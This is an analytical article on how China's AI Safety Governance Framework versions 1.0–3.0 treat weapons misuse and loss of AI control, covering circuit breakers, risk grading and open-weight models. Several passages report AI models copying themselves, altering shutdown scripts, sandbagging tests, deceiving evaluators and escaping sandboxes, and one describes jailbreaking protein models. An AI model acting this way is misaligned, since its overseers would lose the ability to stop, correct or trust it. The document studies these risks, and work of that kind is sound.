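# Catastrophic and loss-of-control risks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

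## The framework, its authors and what version 1.0 said

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese technical document that classifies the risks of artificial intelligence and pairs them with countermeasures. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has issued a new version every September since 2024. Most of the entries cover familiar problems such as biased training data, leaked personal information, false or politically unwelcome content, and interrupted chip supplies. A handful cover catastrophic risks, in which AI helps people build weapons of mass destruction or escapes human control. Version 2.0, dated 15 September 2025, discusses both at greater length than version 1.0.

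Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) reports that version 1.0 was released on 9 September 2024, at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou. TC260 replaced version 2.0 with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

### Who stands behind it, and with what force

Three state bodies were involved in version 2.0. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, guided the work. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting and brought in AI institutions, research institutes and companies. The framework has the standing of a technical document of the third body, TC260. This account comes from the CAC's own announcement, which appears in English in a Geopolitechs newsletter post, *China Releases Upgraded AI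 Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

The framework acknowledges a wide range of contributors, including Alibaba, Huawei, leading laboratories, universities and technical organisations close to the government, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Sheehan and Singer describe TC260 as a body under the CAC, although Xinhua names the Standardization Administration as the agency that formed it. The tie to the CAC probably matters more to the framework's influence than the tie to the Standardization Administration. Developers must file a model with the CAC before they can legally launch it in China (China Media Project, *How China Sees AI Safety*, 2025), so companies have good reason to follow what the CAC's experts think.

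The framework is not legally binding, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. Sheehan and Singer describe it as "not a binding regulatory document", and Qiu (2024), in *Governance framework promotes AI security*, reported that TC260 presented version 1.0 as technical guidance. The closest American counterpart is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also non-binding guidance.

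Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does, and what followed version 1.0 is some evidence for this. In January 2025, four months after its release, TC260 circulated a draft list of the technical standards needed to implement it, and some of them were in effect by that October. But the finished standards they mention cover labels on AI-generated content, not weapons or loss of control of AI systems.

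Sheehan and Singer also concluded that the framework's main audience is domestic. It was released during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away, and version 1.0 was followed by domestic standards. However, TC260 publishes the framework with an official English translation and ties it to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic programme, which suggests a foreign audience. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the passages on catastrophe are better evidence of what Chinese experts believe than a purely diplomatic text would be.

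### How the document is built

All three versions set out principles, then risks, then countermeasures, then practical guidelines. The principles are general: encourage innovation, watch for new risks, combine technology with management, and cooperate abroad. Technical countermeasures are steps that developers, service providers and users can take themselves, such as filtering training data. The other countermeasures, called "comprehensive governance measures", are policies that need institutions, such as a registration scheme or an emergency response system. Version 1.0 groups its guidelines by audience (developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public), while version 2.0 groups them by stage of an AI system's life.

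Version 1.0 has two classes of risk. Inherent risks come from the technology itself: opaque models, poisoned data and flawed software. Application risks come from its use, and the drafters split them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

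Geopolitechs wrongly credits version 1.0 with all three classes of risk, placing job losses, the electricity use of data centres and self-aware AI in a "derivative" class that did not yet exist. Version 1.0 has no entry on data-centre electricity, and it lists self-aware AI among the ethical risks of application. The Geopolitechs author most likely applied the newer scheme to the older text.

### One word for safety and security

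The Chinese title contains the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually distinguish the two. Safety concerns harm from design flaws, malfunctions or foreseeable mistakes, while security concerns harm from attackers, thieves and saboteurs. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), borrows a definition from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety is about what a system may do to its surroundings and security is about what the surroundings may do to the system.

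Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's school of cyber science, thinks using the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security causes practical harm. For example, the makers of a self-driving car might argue that they have a safeguard for every hazard they identified, but an attacker could then install a false software update that changes how the car perceives obstacles. This security failure would defeat the safety argument. If the review documents mention only *anquan* problems, reviewers may recheck the list of hazards and never ask for a model of possible attackers. Zhao proposes a separate word for security, *anbao* (安保), in scholarly and engineering writing, but would keep the established names of laws and standards.

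The framework's English names show the ambiguity. TC260 translates the title as "AI Safety Governance Framework", while Xinhua's English report on the release called it a framework on "security governance". The two catastrophic risks also fall on different sides of Zhao's distinction, because a terrorist who gets weapons advice from a chatbot is an adversary, whereas a system can resist its operators without an adversary being involved.

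In Chinese official usage, *anquan* also covers the political security of the state. China Media Project examined the AI standards that the CAC released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, refreshed every month. Version 1.0 shows some of the same concern, since its entry on harmful content lists "ideological security" among the things under threat. A document with *anquan* in its title may therefore have nothing to do with catastrophe, so any claim that Chinese regulators worry about extreme risks has to be based on specific clauses.

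### Loss of control and weapons misuse

Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means, in plain terms, that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese writers had no settled technical definition of the term when TC260 drafted versions 1.0 and 2.0. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, reported this in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, a bilingual glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The glossary is dated 28 December 2025, three months after version 2.0 came out.

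Li starts from the ordinary meaning of control, which is keeping a thing within bounds. This requires that someone can assess it accurately and correct its course. Control can then be lost in two ways: the thing may stop working according to its rules or to human wishes, or people may lose their ability to manage it. Under Li's proposed definition, which draws on version 2.0's description of AI escaping human control, it is enough that either the system fails to pursue the goals people intended or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

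That "or" makes the definition very broad. It covers a trading program that misreads its instructions, even if an engineer can switch it off immediately. It also covers a system that behaves perfectly but that nobody could stop if it started to misbehave. Most people who fear loss of control have in mind a system that both misbehaves and cannot be stopped, which would require "and" instead.

Li also offers two tests from international law for when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as to fund, train or equip it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. Li suggests putting "the AI system" in place of the armed group. The analogy is loose because lawyers use these tests to decide whether a state must answer for what a group did, while the worry about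 AI is whether anyone could have prevented what the system did.

Both versions also use "loss of control" more loosely. Version 1.0's clause on economic and social risks, 3.2.2(a), lists it beside interruptions and falling performance in fields such as finance, energy and self-driving cars. There it means ordinary system failure caused by improper use or outside attack. Version 2.0 applies the term to weapons knowledge that escapes existing controls, and Li's glossary includes that sense too.

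Weapons misuse means using an AI system to get knowledge or practical help for making or using weapons that can kill on a large scale. This knowledge is often dual-use, meaning that the same chemistry or biology also serves medicine and industry. Western documents usually group the weapons as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). TC260 lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, so its list includes a means of delivery but leaves out radiological devices.

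### The catastrophic risks in the 2024 text

Both risks were already in version 1.0. Whatever version 2.0 added, it did not introduce them to the framework.

The weapons clause in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is 3.2.2(c), listed among the real-world risks under misuse of dual-use items and technologies. Few people have the skill to make a biological weapon, and TC260 feared that AI would remove this protection by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use the weapons the clause lists. The same clause covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. TC260 put more common forms of hacking, such as phishing and password cracking, in a separate clause on cyberspace, so it evidently grouped automated cyber weapons with the graver threats to national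 security and public health.

Clause 3.2.4(c) is a single sentence on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". It describes AI that acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and tries to seize control from humans. The clause does not explain how one step would lead to another, or what would signal that the danger was closer. Self-awareness is an odd inclusion, since a program could copy itself or obtain computing power without being aware of anything. The clause is also oddly placed, coming last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order.

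For weapons, the drafters supplied two measures that name the danger directly:

- Clause 4.1.2(c) tells developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data.
- Clause 4.2.2(b) calls for a better ability to trace the end use of AI systems, in order to prevent uses such as the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction.

Filtering applies before a model is trained, and tracing applies once it is in use. A model cannot repeat a recipe that was not in its training data, but no filter can remove the general chemistry and biology that a useful model needs. Tracing is meant to catch what the filter misses. It works best when a company runs the model on its own servers and can see who asks for what. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the developer may see nothing after the download. TC260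 urged in clause 5.5 of the same document that AI technologies be made available under open-source terms, but it did not discuss how that would fit with tracing.

Clause 5.1 applies more broadly, proposing that the authorities grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and register those "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in specific industries. Registered systems would need safety protection from design to maintenance. This is the only measure in version 1.0 that singles out systems for their raw capability, so it is relevant to both catastrophic risks. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold and did not say who would keep the register.

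Version 1.0 has no measure specifically for loss of control. Its technical measures for ethical risks consist of one clause against discrimination and another, 4.2.4(b), that calls for efficient emergency controls on AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. It also includes a call for emergency plans and drills (5.7). Its guidance for users in key sectors is to keep AI under human authorisation and control (6.3(h)) and to be ready to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident (6.3(i)). These measures would help a hospital whose diagnostic software breaks down, but would do little against a system that copies itself elsewhere or tries to keep its operators out.

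Concordia AI, an organisation that follows Chinese work on AI safety, noticed the gap within weeks. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, credited version 1.0 with substantial treatment of the risks from the most advanced AI, but found that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". The text supports this criticism on loss of control, but the criticism is a little harsh on weapons, because clauses 4.1.2(c) and 4.2.2(b) both name nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, though neither explains how a developer should carry out the measure.

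## What version 2.0 says about weapons and loss of control

TC260 replaced version 1.0 after only a year, and the drafters explained why in the preface to version 2.0. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, quotes their view that breakthroughs in AI had been "beyond expectation". They said that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had made AI much more capable, and that efficient, lightweight open-weight models had made it much easier to deploy.

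The drafters gave more capable models and the spread of small open-weight models as reasons for the whole revision, but both matter for catastrophic risks. A more capable model could better help someone trying to make a weapon, and would be harder to stop if it resisted its operators. The spread of small open-weight models makes misuse harder to trace. Chinese developers had released many of the open models, as Sheehan and Singer point out, so the drafters were partly reacting to their own country's products.

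### A new principle

Version 2.0 adds a fifth principle, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, to the four in version 1.0. Lin (2025) paraphrases the aim as avoiding "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development" in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily.

The principle is too general for a developer to act on. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), the drafters also called for more consensus on tackling loss-of-control risks together. This suggests they did not think an agreed response existed yet.

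Two Chinese experts wrote commentaries to explain and promote the new version. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because the main goal had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang also wrote that the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

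Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, described the new principle as a guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates and credited it with bringing "existential risks" into policy, such as AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

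Neither commentary is an independent assessment. Wang's appeared on the website of the CAC, which had guided the drafting. Hong's claim also gives version 2.0 too much credit, since both examples were already in version 1.0. Hong also presented version 2.0 as a step towards international norms, but the measures Jiang reports in support are labels on AI-generated content and tools for detecting deepfakes, which have little to do with catastrophic risks.

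The commentaries are better evidence of what the CAC was happy to see emphasised. The CAC's binding rules on AI have mainly controlled politically sensitive content, yet it posted an argument on its official website that AI governance should protect the survival of humanity.

### Weapons knowledge

Framework 2.0 also uses the phrase "loss of control" for the weapons risk, where it refers to the know-how behind missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In this looser sense, knowledge escapes control, and the AI system may be working properly and obeying its user. The phrase "loss of control" in version 2.0 therefore does not always indicate concern about AI that resists humans.

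Unlike version 1.0, version 2.0 explains how weapons knowledge would spread. The explanation starts with the very broad datasets that developers use to train models, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer think this is perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge during training.

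Retrieval tools can then add to what the model learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database or the web for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The model can therefore explain a technical paper that was never in its training data, or combine facts from scattered public sources that a person without expertise might struggle to find or put together.

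Extremists or terrorists could use such a system to acquire know-how, and the drafters feared that they might "even" design, manufacture, synthesise and use the weapons. The step from know-how to weapons is the weakest in the argument, because someone with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the passage Jiang quotes doesn't indicate how much of the difficulty AI would remove.

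AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 predicts that the result would be weaker control regimes (the treaties, export licences and inspections that states use to stop such weapons from spreading). This would raise the risks to peace and security in every region. The table compares the new clause with the one in version 1.0.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might use AI to get weapons | Non-experts | Extremists or terrorists |
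| How AI would help them | It greatly reduces the skill they need | Training data and retrieval tools give them knowledge |
| What they might do | Design, synthesise, acquire and use the weapons | Acquire know-how, then design, manufacture, synthesise and use the weapons |
| What is at stake | National, economic and public health security | Existing control regimes, and peace and security in all regions |
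| Cyber weapons | In the same clause | Not in the name of the risk |

The explanation of how AI would help is the most substantial addition. The new clause also describes the danger as international, while version 1.0 put national security first. Smaller differences in wording deserve less weight because English versions of the text vary. For example, Jiang refers to terrorists acquiring "relevant know-how", while Sheehan and Singer quote "relevant knowledge".

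It is unclear how version 2.0 treats cyber weapons. Zhang and colleagues list them among the weapons of mass destruction that the framework covers, but they summarise the 2024 and 2025 versions together, so the item may come from the 2024 text. The drafters may have moved cyber weapons in with ordinary cyberattacks, which already had their own clause in version 1.0.

One of the countermeasures for weapons is for developers to exclude sensitive data about them from training. The wording that Sheehan and Singer quote is almost identical to clause 4.1.2(c) of version 1.0. The drafters improved their account of the danger but not this remedy. Excluding data from training does nothing about retrieval, because retrieval tools supply documents after training. To deal with that, developers would have to restrict what the tools can fetch or check answers before users see them.

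Chinese researchers were already working on ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models after training. AI Safety in China describes a method from Peking University and Tsinghua University that alters a model's internal representations so that even retraining cannot recover the erased information. The researchers tested it partly on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and found that it worked better than the alternatives. A model with retrieval tools could still look up the same information from outside sources.

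The newsletter also covers a test of protein models, which generate biological sequences and structures. Researchers from Peking University and other institutions tried to make these models produce harmful output, using 429 proteins from toxins and viruses. Up to 70 per cent of their attempts succeeded despite safety filters. Regenerating a known protein on a computer is far from making a weapon, but the result suggests that safeguards for specialised biological models need separate attention.

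### AI that escapes human control

Version 2.0 classes loss of control under derivative risks, a new category for AI's wider effects on society. Version 1.0 classed it under the ethical risks of application. The move probably does not reflect a new view of loss of control in particular, since the entries on bias and the traditional social order moved to the same category.

The new position of loss of control, alongside job losses and electricity use, is still awkward. Those two problems grow as more people use AI, whereas a single system could escape control inside a laboratory before anyone had released it.

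According to the clause Jiang quotes, "it cannot be excluded" that AI will one day make sudden and unexpected "leaps" in intelligence. It might acquire external resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek external power, and so compete with humanity for control. Version 1.0 listed the same four behaviours in the same order.

The sudden leap is new in version 2.0. Version 1.0 attributed the risk to the fast development of AI, which could still be gradual enough for regulators to follow. A sudden leap would give them less time to respond, and the behaviour of earlier models might give no warning. This fits the preface, where TC260 admits that a single year of progress surprised it. But the clause still does not explain why a more intelligent system would seek resources or power.

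"Cannot be excluded" is a weak claim, since it is compatible with a very small probability and gives no date. The English text of version 1.0 said more directly that "there is a risk". The difference could come from the translation, and the drafters gave loss of control more attention elsewhere in version 2.0, so the weaker wording does not necessarily mean they took the risk less seriously.

Researchers can already test for one of the four behaviours, self-replication. AI Safety in China summarises a 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory paper in which researchers placed AI agents in two situations where copying themselves might seem useful: a sudden rise in system load and a cut in the agent's resources. More than half of the 21 models tended towards what the researchers called "uncontrolled self-replication".

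The researchers designed these situations to bring out the behaviour, so the result does not show that the models would copy themselves in ordinary use or get past real security. It does suggest that the drafters were wrong to treat self-replication as only a future risk.

### Circuit breakers and human authority

Version 1.0 had no measure specifically for loss of control, so the drafters made more progress on that risk than on weapons. According to Sheehan and Singer, the drafters suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker normally stops a system automatically when a measurement passes a limit. One-click control presumably lets an operator stop the system or take it over with a single action.

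Both could work well on a system that stays in one place, such as a trading program or a factory robot, but they would be much less useful against the kind of AI the drafters describe. If a system had copied itself to other computers, stopping the original would leave the copies running. Engineers must also decide in advance what should trigger an automatic breaker, which is difficult if the leap in intelligence is unexpected.

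Zhang and colleagues distinguish fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, from fire escapes, which limit losses once a fire has started. They are more interested in preventive AI measures, and circuit breakers are closer to fire escapes.

Geopolitechs also cites version rollback as an example of the more detailed guidance in version 2.0. The idea was already in clause 6.1(f) of version 1.0, under which developers should keep commercial products able to revert to previous versions. Rollback helps when a new version misbehaves and the developer still controls it.

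A new appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", also lists human control first. It calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". Version 1.0 gave similar advice to users in key sectors, while the appendix applies it to AI systems in general.

This advice suits a system that makes a recommendation and waits for an answer, such as software that helps a doctor with a diagnosis. An AI agent may take thousands of small steps, too many for people to review, so the advice's effect depends heavily on which stages count as critical. People may also have authority they can't use effectively. An engineer may be allowed to shut a system down but lack the means, or may approve a harmful plan because the system described it misleadingly.

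Jiang reports that the appendix also includes value alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour fit human values. Successful alignment would address the cause of the problem, since an aligned system would not try to escape human control. However, this repeats version 1.0's request for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", and existing alignment methods are still imperfect.

### Open-weight models

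Circuit breakers and human approval work only if the operator is willing to use them. The operator of an open-weight model is whoever downloaded it, and that person may be trying to build a weapon.

The drafters recognised part of this problem. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open weights. The drafters worried that defects in an open model could spread to the many products built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models".

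Sheehan and Singer were unsatisfied with the proposed countermeasure, which is to better assess how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. This could help with accidental defects, which version 1.0 had already raised in its clause on model reuse. But a criminal who retrains a model to help with weapons is changing it on purpose, and an assessment of the original model could at most show how easy it would be to retrain this way.

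Excluding weapons data from training gives some protection even after someone downloads the model, because the user cannot simply switch that protection off. The user could still retrain the model on the missing material or connect it to a retrieval tool.

Researchers at South China University of Technology have tried to make harmful retraining less useful. They taught a model to answer dangerous requests with harmless, irrelevant text, so it might respond to a request for bomb-making instructions by explaining how to make coffee. Retraining the model to comply then damages its general ability to follow instructions. According to AI Safety in China, the method did better than other approaches on several benchmarks. It is a more direct response to malicious models than the measure in version 2.0.

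A group of Chinese legal and industry experts argued in the journal Science that Chinese regulation encourages innovation partly because it exempts the open-sourcing of models. The group included the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. But they also acknowledged possible "extreme risks" from dangerous misuse of open models, and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, the most capable ones.

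### Thresholds and halting development

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must take extra precautions. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers announce which dangerous abilities they will test for, which results would cross a threshold, and what protections would follow. Developers would then repeat the tests at set intervals. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the developer might have to restrict access to it or delay its release.

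Sheehan and Singer, SESEC and Geopolitechs describe no measure in version 2.0 that sets a threshold of this kind or a condition for halting development. A circuit breaker stops a running system, but does not determine whether a company should build a more powerful one.

Zhang and colleagues discuss version 2.0 and still recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers adopt policies with thresholds. This suggests that version 2.0 does not already impose these requirements.

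The nearest equivalent to a capability threshold in version 2.0 is probably its new method of risk grading, which considers a system's level of intelligence, application and scale. Version 1.0's proposal to register the most capable systems was closer to such a threshold. None of these four accounts mentions that proposal in connection with version 2.0, so it is unclear whether the drafters kept it.

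Thresholds are only as reliable as the tests used to apply them. The drafters recommended an AI safety assessment system, but Sheehan and Singer note that the science of measuring AI risks is still immature in China and elsewhere. Testing would be harder if models made the sudden leaps that the drafters feared, because a model could be well below a threshold in one test and well above it in the next. Developers would need to test often during training and set thresholds well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

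## How much weight the state gives these risks

The state commits itself to little by including a clause in a non-binding document. Officials' later actions, such as turning the clause into a standard or preparing for the emergency it describes, are better evidence of how seriously they take it. Version 2.0's method for grading risks is a useful starting point because it is meant to separate grave risks from minor ones.

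### The grading method

In an appendix, TC260 sets out a method for grading risks by the AI system's level of intelligence, its application and the scale of its use. The five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. SESEC points out that version 1.0 had only the concept of grading AI systems, while version 2.0 grades risks. The same model could therefore get different grades in a toy and in a hospital.

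TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt the method to their own field. This makes sense for ordinary applications, since a health regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a cybersecurity committee does. It works less well for catastrophic risks, because a general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen doesn't belong to any one sector.

Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Neither they nor SESEC describes a formula for combining the three factors. That matters if, for example, a grader has to assess both an open-weight model with expert knowledge of biology that people have downloaded five million times and an autonomous agent that runs the water supply of a city of two million.

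| Factor | Biology model | Water agent | What the grader has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of intelligence | Expert in biology, average elsewhere | Good at running pumps, poor at anything else | Whether to score general ability or the most dangerous ability |
| Application | Mostly homework and drug research, possibly weapons | Essential public service | Whether to grade the usual use or the worst one |
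| Scale | Five million downloads | One installation, two million people | Whether to count copies, users or possible victims |

Suppose the grader scores each factor from 1 to 5 and takes the average. The biology model might get 4 for intelligence, 2 for its usual application and 5 for scale, which averages about 3.7 and rounds to "major". If the grader scores its worst application instead, the 2 becomes a 5 and the grade rises to "extremely serious". The water agent might get 3, 5 and 1 on the same factors, which makes it "considerable", but counting the people it serves could raise the 1 to a 4 and the grade to "major". If the grader uses the highest score instead of the average, both systems are "extremely serious" with any of these scores.

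Scale is an especially poor guide to catastrophic risk, since a single malicious user could misuse a system for weapons, and a system could escape from a laboratory before it has any users. The three factors also leave out whether anyone could stop the system, which is the central question in loss of control. Some graders might count this under application or intelligence, but others might not.

### From the appendix to standards

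Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading. SESEC gives its title as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The word "Application" suggests that the standard will grade particular uses of AI, so it may not cover a model's dangerous abilities before anyone uses the model.

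Work on the standard seems to have moved slowly. A year later, version 3.0 still had an appendix of grading principles, and the official release notice that Xinhua carried did not mention a finished standard. Sheehan and Singer expected binding standards to come quickly, which has so far been more accurate for content labels than for risk grading.

China National Radio (2026), in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, reports that version 3.0 puts more emphasis on grading and on matching safety measures to the level of risk. In the report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre that helped draft version 3.0, named three gaps in the regular testing of AI: tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components, and for the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrail tests could help against weapons misuse, but Wang did not mention tests for dangerous biological knowledge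 or for resistance to human control.

TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety standards. Zhou Bowen leads it, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast transcript from May 2026. Zhou heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers ran the self-replication tests, so he knows the evidence on loss of control. Concordia AI is also a member of the group, which gives it good access to the subject for its newsletter, but also a reason to view the work favorably.

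### Emergencies and agents

TC260 published a guideline on AI emergencies on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0. It covers three types of incident: harmful or illegal content, data security failures and cyberattacks. Companies judge severity by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The four tiers range from "general" to "especially major", which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

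Under the guideline, companies should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators. Companies may also have to suspend a service or retrain a model. According to AI Safety in China, the guideline refers only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and does not mention loss of control or other dangerous misuse.

If a company's model gave a terrorist useful advice about a pathogen, the company would have to classify this as a content incident, the same category as an illegal post. If a model copied itself to outside servers, the company might classify it as a cyberattack, even though there was no attacker. The teams and reporting channels would still be useful either way, but suspending the service would not stop the copies.

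TC260 went further in a 90-page report on AI agents, summarised in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats. Most are everyday operational problems, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

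These measures would help with both kinds of problem, because an agent that cannot open new accounts or rent servers is less likely to leak data and has fewer ways to escape. Regulators may therefore reduce the risk of loss of control without making it a priority. But designers of ordinary safeguards plan for agents that make mistakes, not for capable agents that might look for ways around the safeguards.

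The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. One would classify agent applications by security, so TC260 is extending its grading work to agents. A general security framework will probably appear first.

The CAC took a similar step in May 2026, when it and other bodies jointly issued guidelines on agents. Under the guidelines, developers are to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. That term covers failures that pose no threat to humanity, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

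### What changed in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. It now puts agents first, calling for stronger prevention of "prominent risks" such as agents whose behaviour escapes control. It also calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. The introduction to the principles calls for research into agreed rules for handling catastrophic AI risks.

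The most striking change is in the preface, where the Chinese text says that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which can then do the same faster. The drafters ask people to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The Korea Times's summary of a column by Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, softens the claim to a warning that AI "may show a self-accelerating trend".

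Version 2.0 said only that a sudden leap in intelligence could not be ruled out. Version 3.0 adds recursive self-improvement, one explanation of how such a leap might happen.

Version 3.0 also treats some of the behaviour behind loss of control as a present problem. Clause 2.1.1(d) warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box beside the clause gives examples from industry reports:

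- Some models refused to stop after a shutdown instruction and altered or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems in order to improve their scores.

The new clause is among the inherent risks, while the wider danger of AI escaping human control remains a derivative risk. This arrangement is better than version 2.0's because developers can test for the behaviour in the clause before they release a model. The clause also makes the older description less mysterious, since a model might resist shutdown simply because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.

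The drafters had recent cases to draw on. The Straits Times reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. After that, a Chinese regulator could no longer regard such behaviour as a problem only for American companies.

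Framework 2.0 gives much more space to managing agents in operation than to the extreme scenario. The new appendix on agents takes up about nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the grading principles and two for the principles of trustworthy AI. Derivative risks, the class that includes the extreme scenario, get about two pages in the main text, and the technical measures against the whole class get about one.

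The clearest change on weapons concerns cyberattacks. Version 2.0 was unclear about where cyber weapons belonged, but version 3.0 has a separate group of clauses on AI and cybersecurity. One clause warns that attackers could build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. Another describes an agent with a legitimate task that decides by itself to attack a computer system. Such an attack would do the kind of damage typical of misuse, but its cause would be typical of loss of control. The preface names automated cyberattacks among the new dangers but does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

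Version 3.0 is also more specific about open-weight models. TC260 acknowledges that users may remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot update every copy to fix a fault. In the same clause, it criticises closed models for being hard for outsiders to audit, so it does not treat openness as the more dangerous choice.

The CAC had drawn attention to both catastrophic risks just before version 3.0 came out. On 10 September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" ("AIxBio" means the combination of AI and biology). This matters because the regulator that guides the framework was now raising the two risks itself, although flagging them does not oblige developers to do anything.

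The concern with biology also fills a gap in the white paper on arms control that the central government published in November 2025. The white paper described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear and biological weapons did not mention AI, as the newsletter AI Safety in China noted. The newsletter suggested that the government may have singled out chemicals simply to publicise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

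### How the risks rank against others

The lowest official ranking of loss of control comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A CAICT report from November 2025 ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at medium, because they are likely, though less damaging.

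CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. But its method underweights any danger that seems distant. If a countermeasure takes ten years to develop, a government may need to start work on it long before the risk becomes likely.

The ranking also predates the incidents of 2026 and version 3.0 of the framework, which acknowledges that some models already resist shutdown. CAICT might now score both likelihood and technological maturity higher. CAICT answers to a different ministry from the CAC, so its report does not show how the framework's sponsors would rank the risk.

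CAICT's report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. CAICT put its practical work into cyber misuse, which it could already measure. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Chinese companies and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts.

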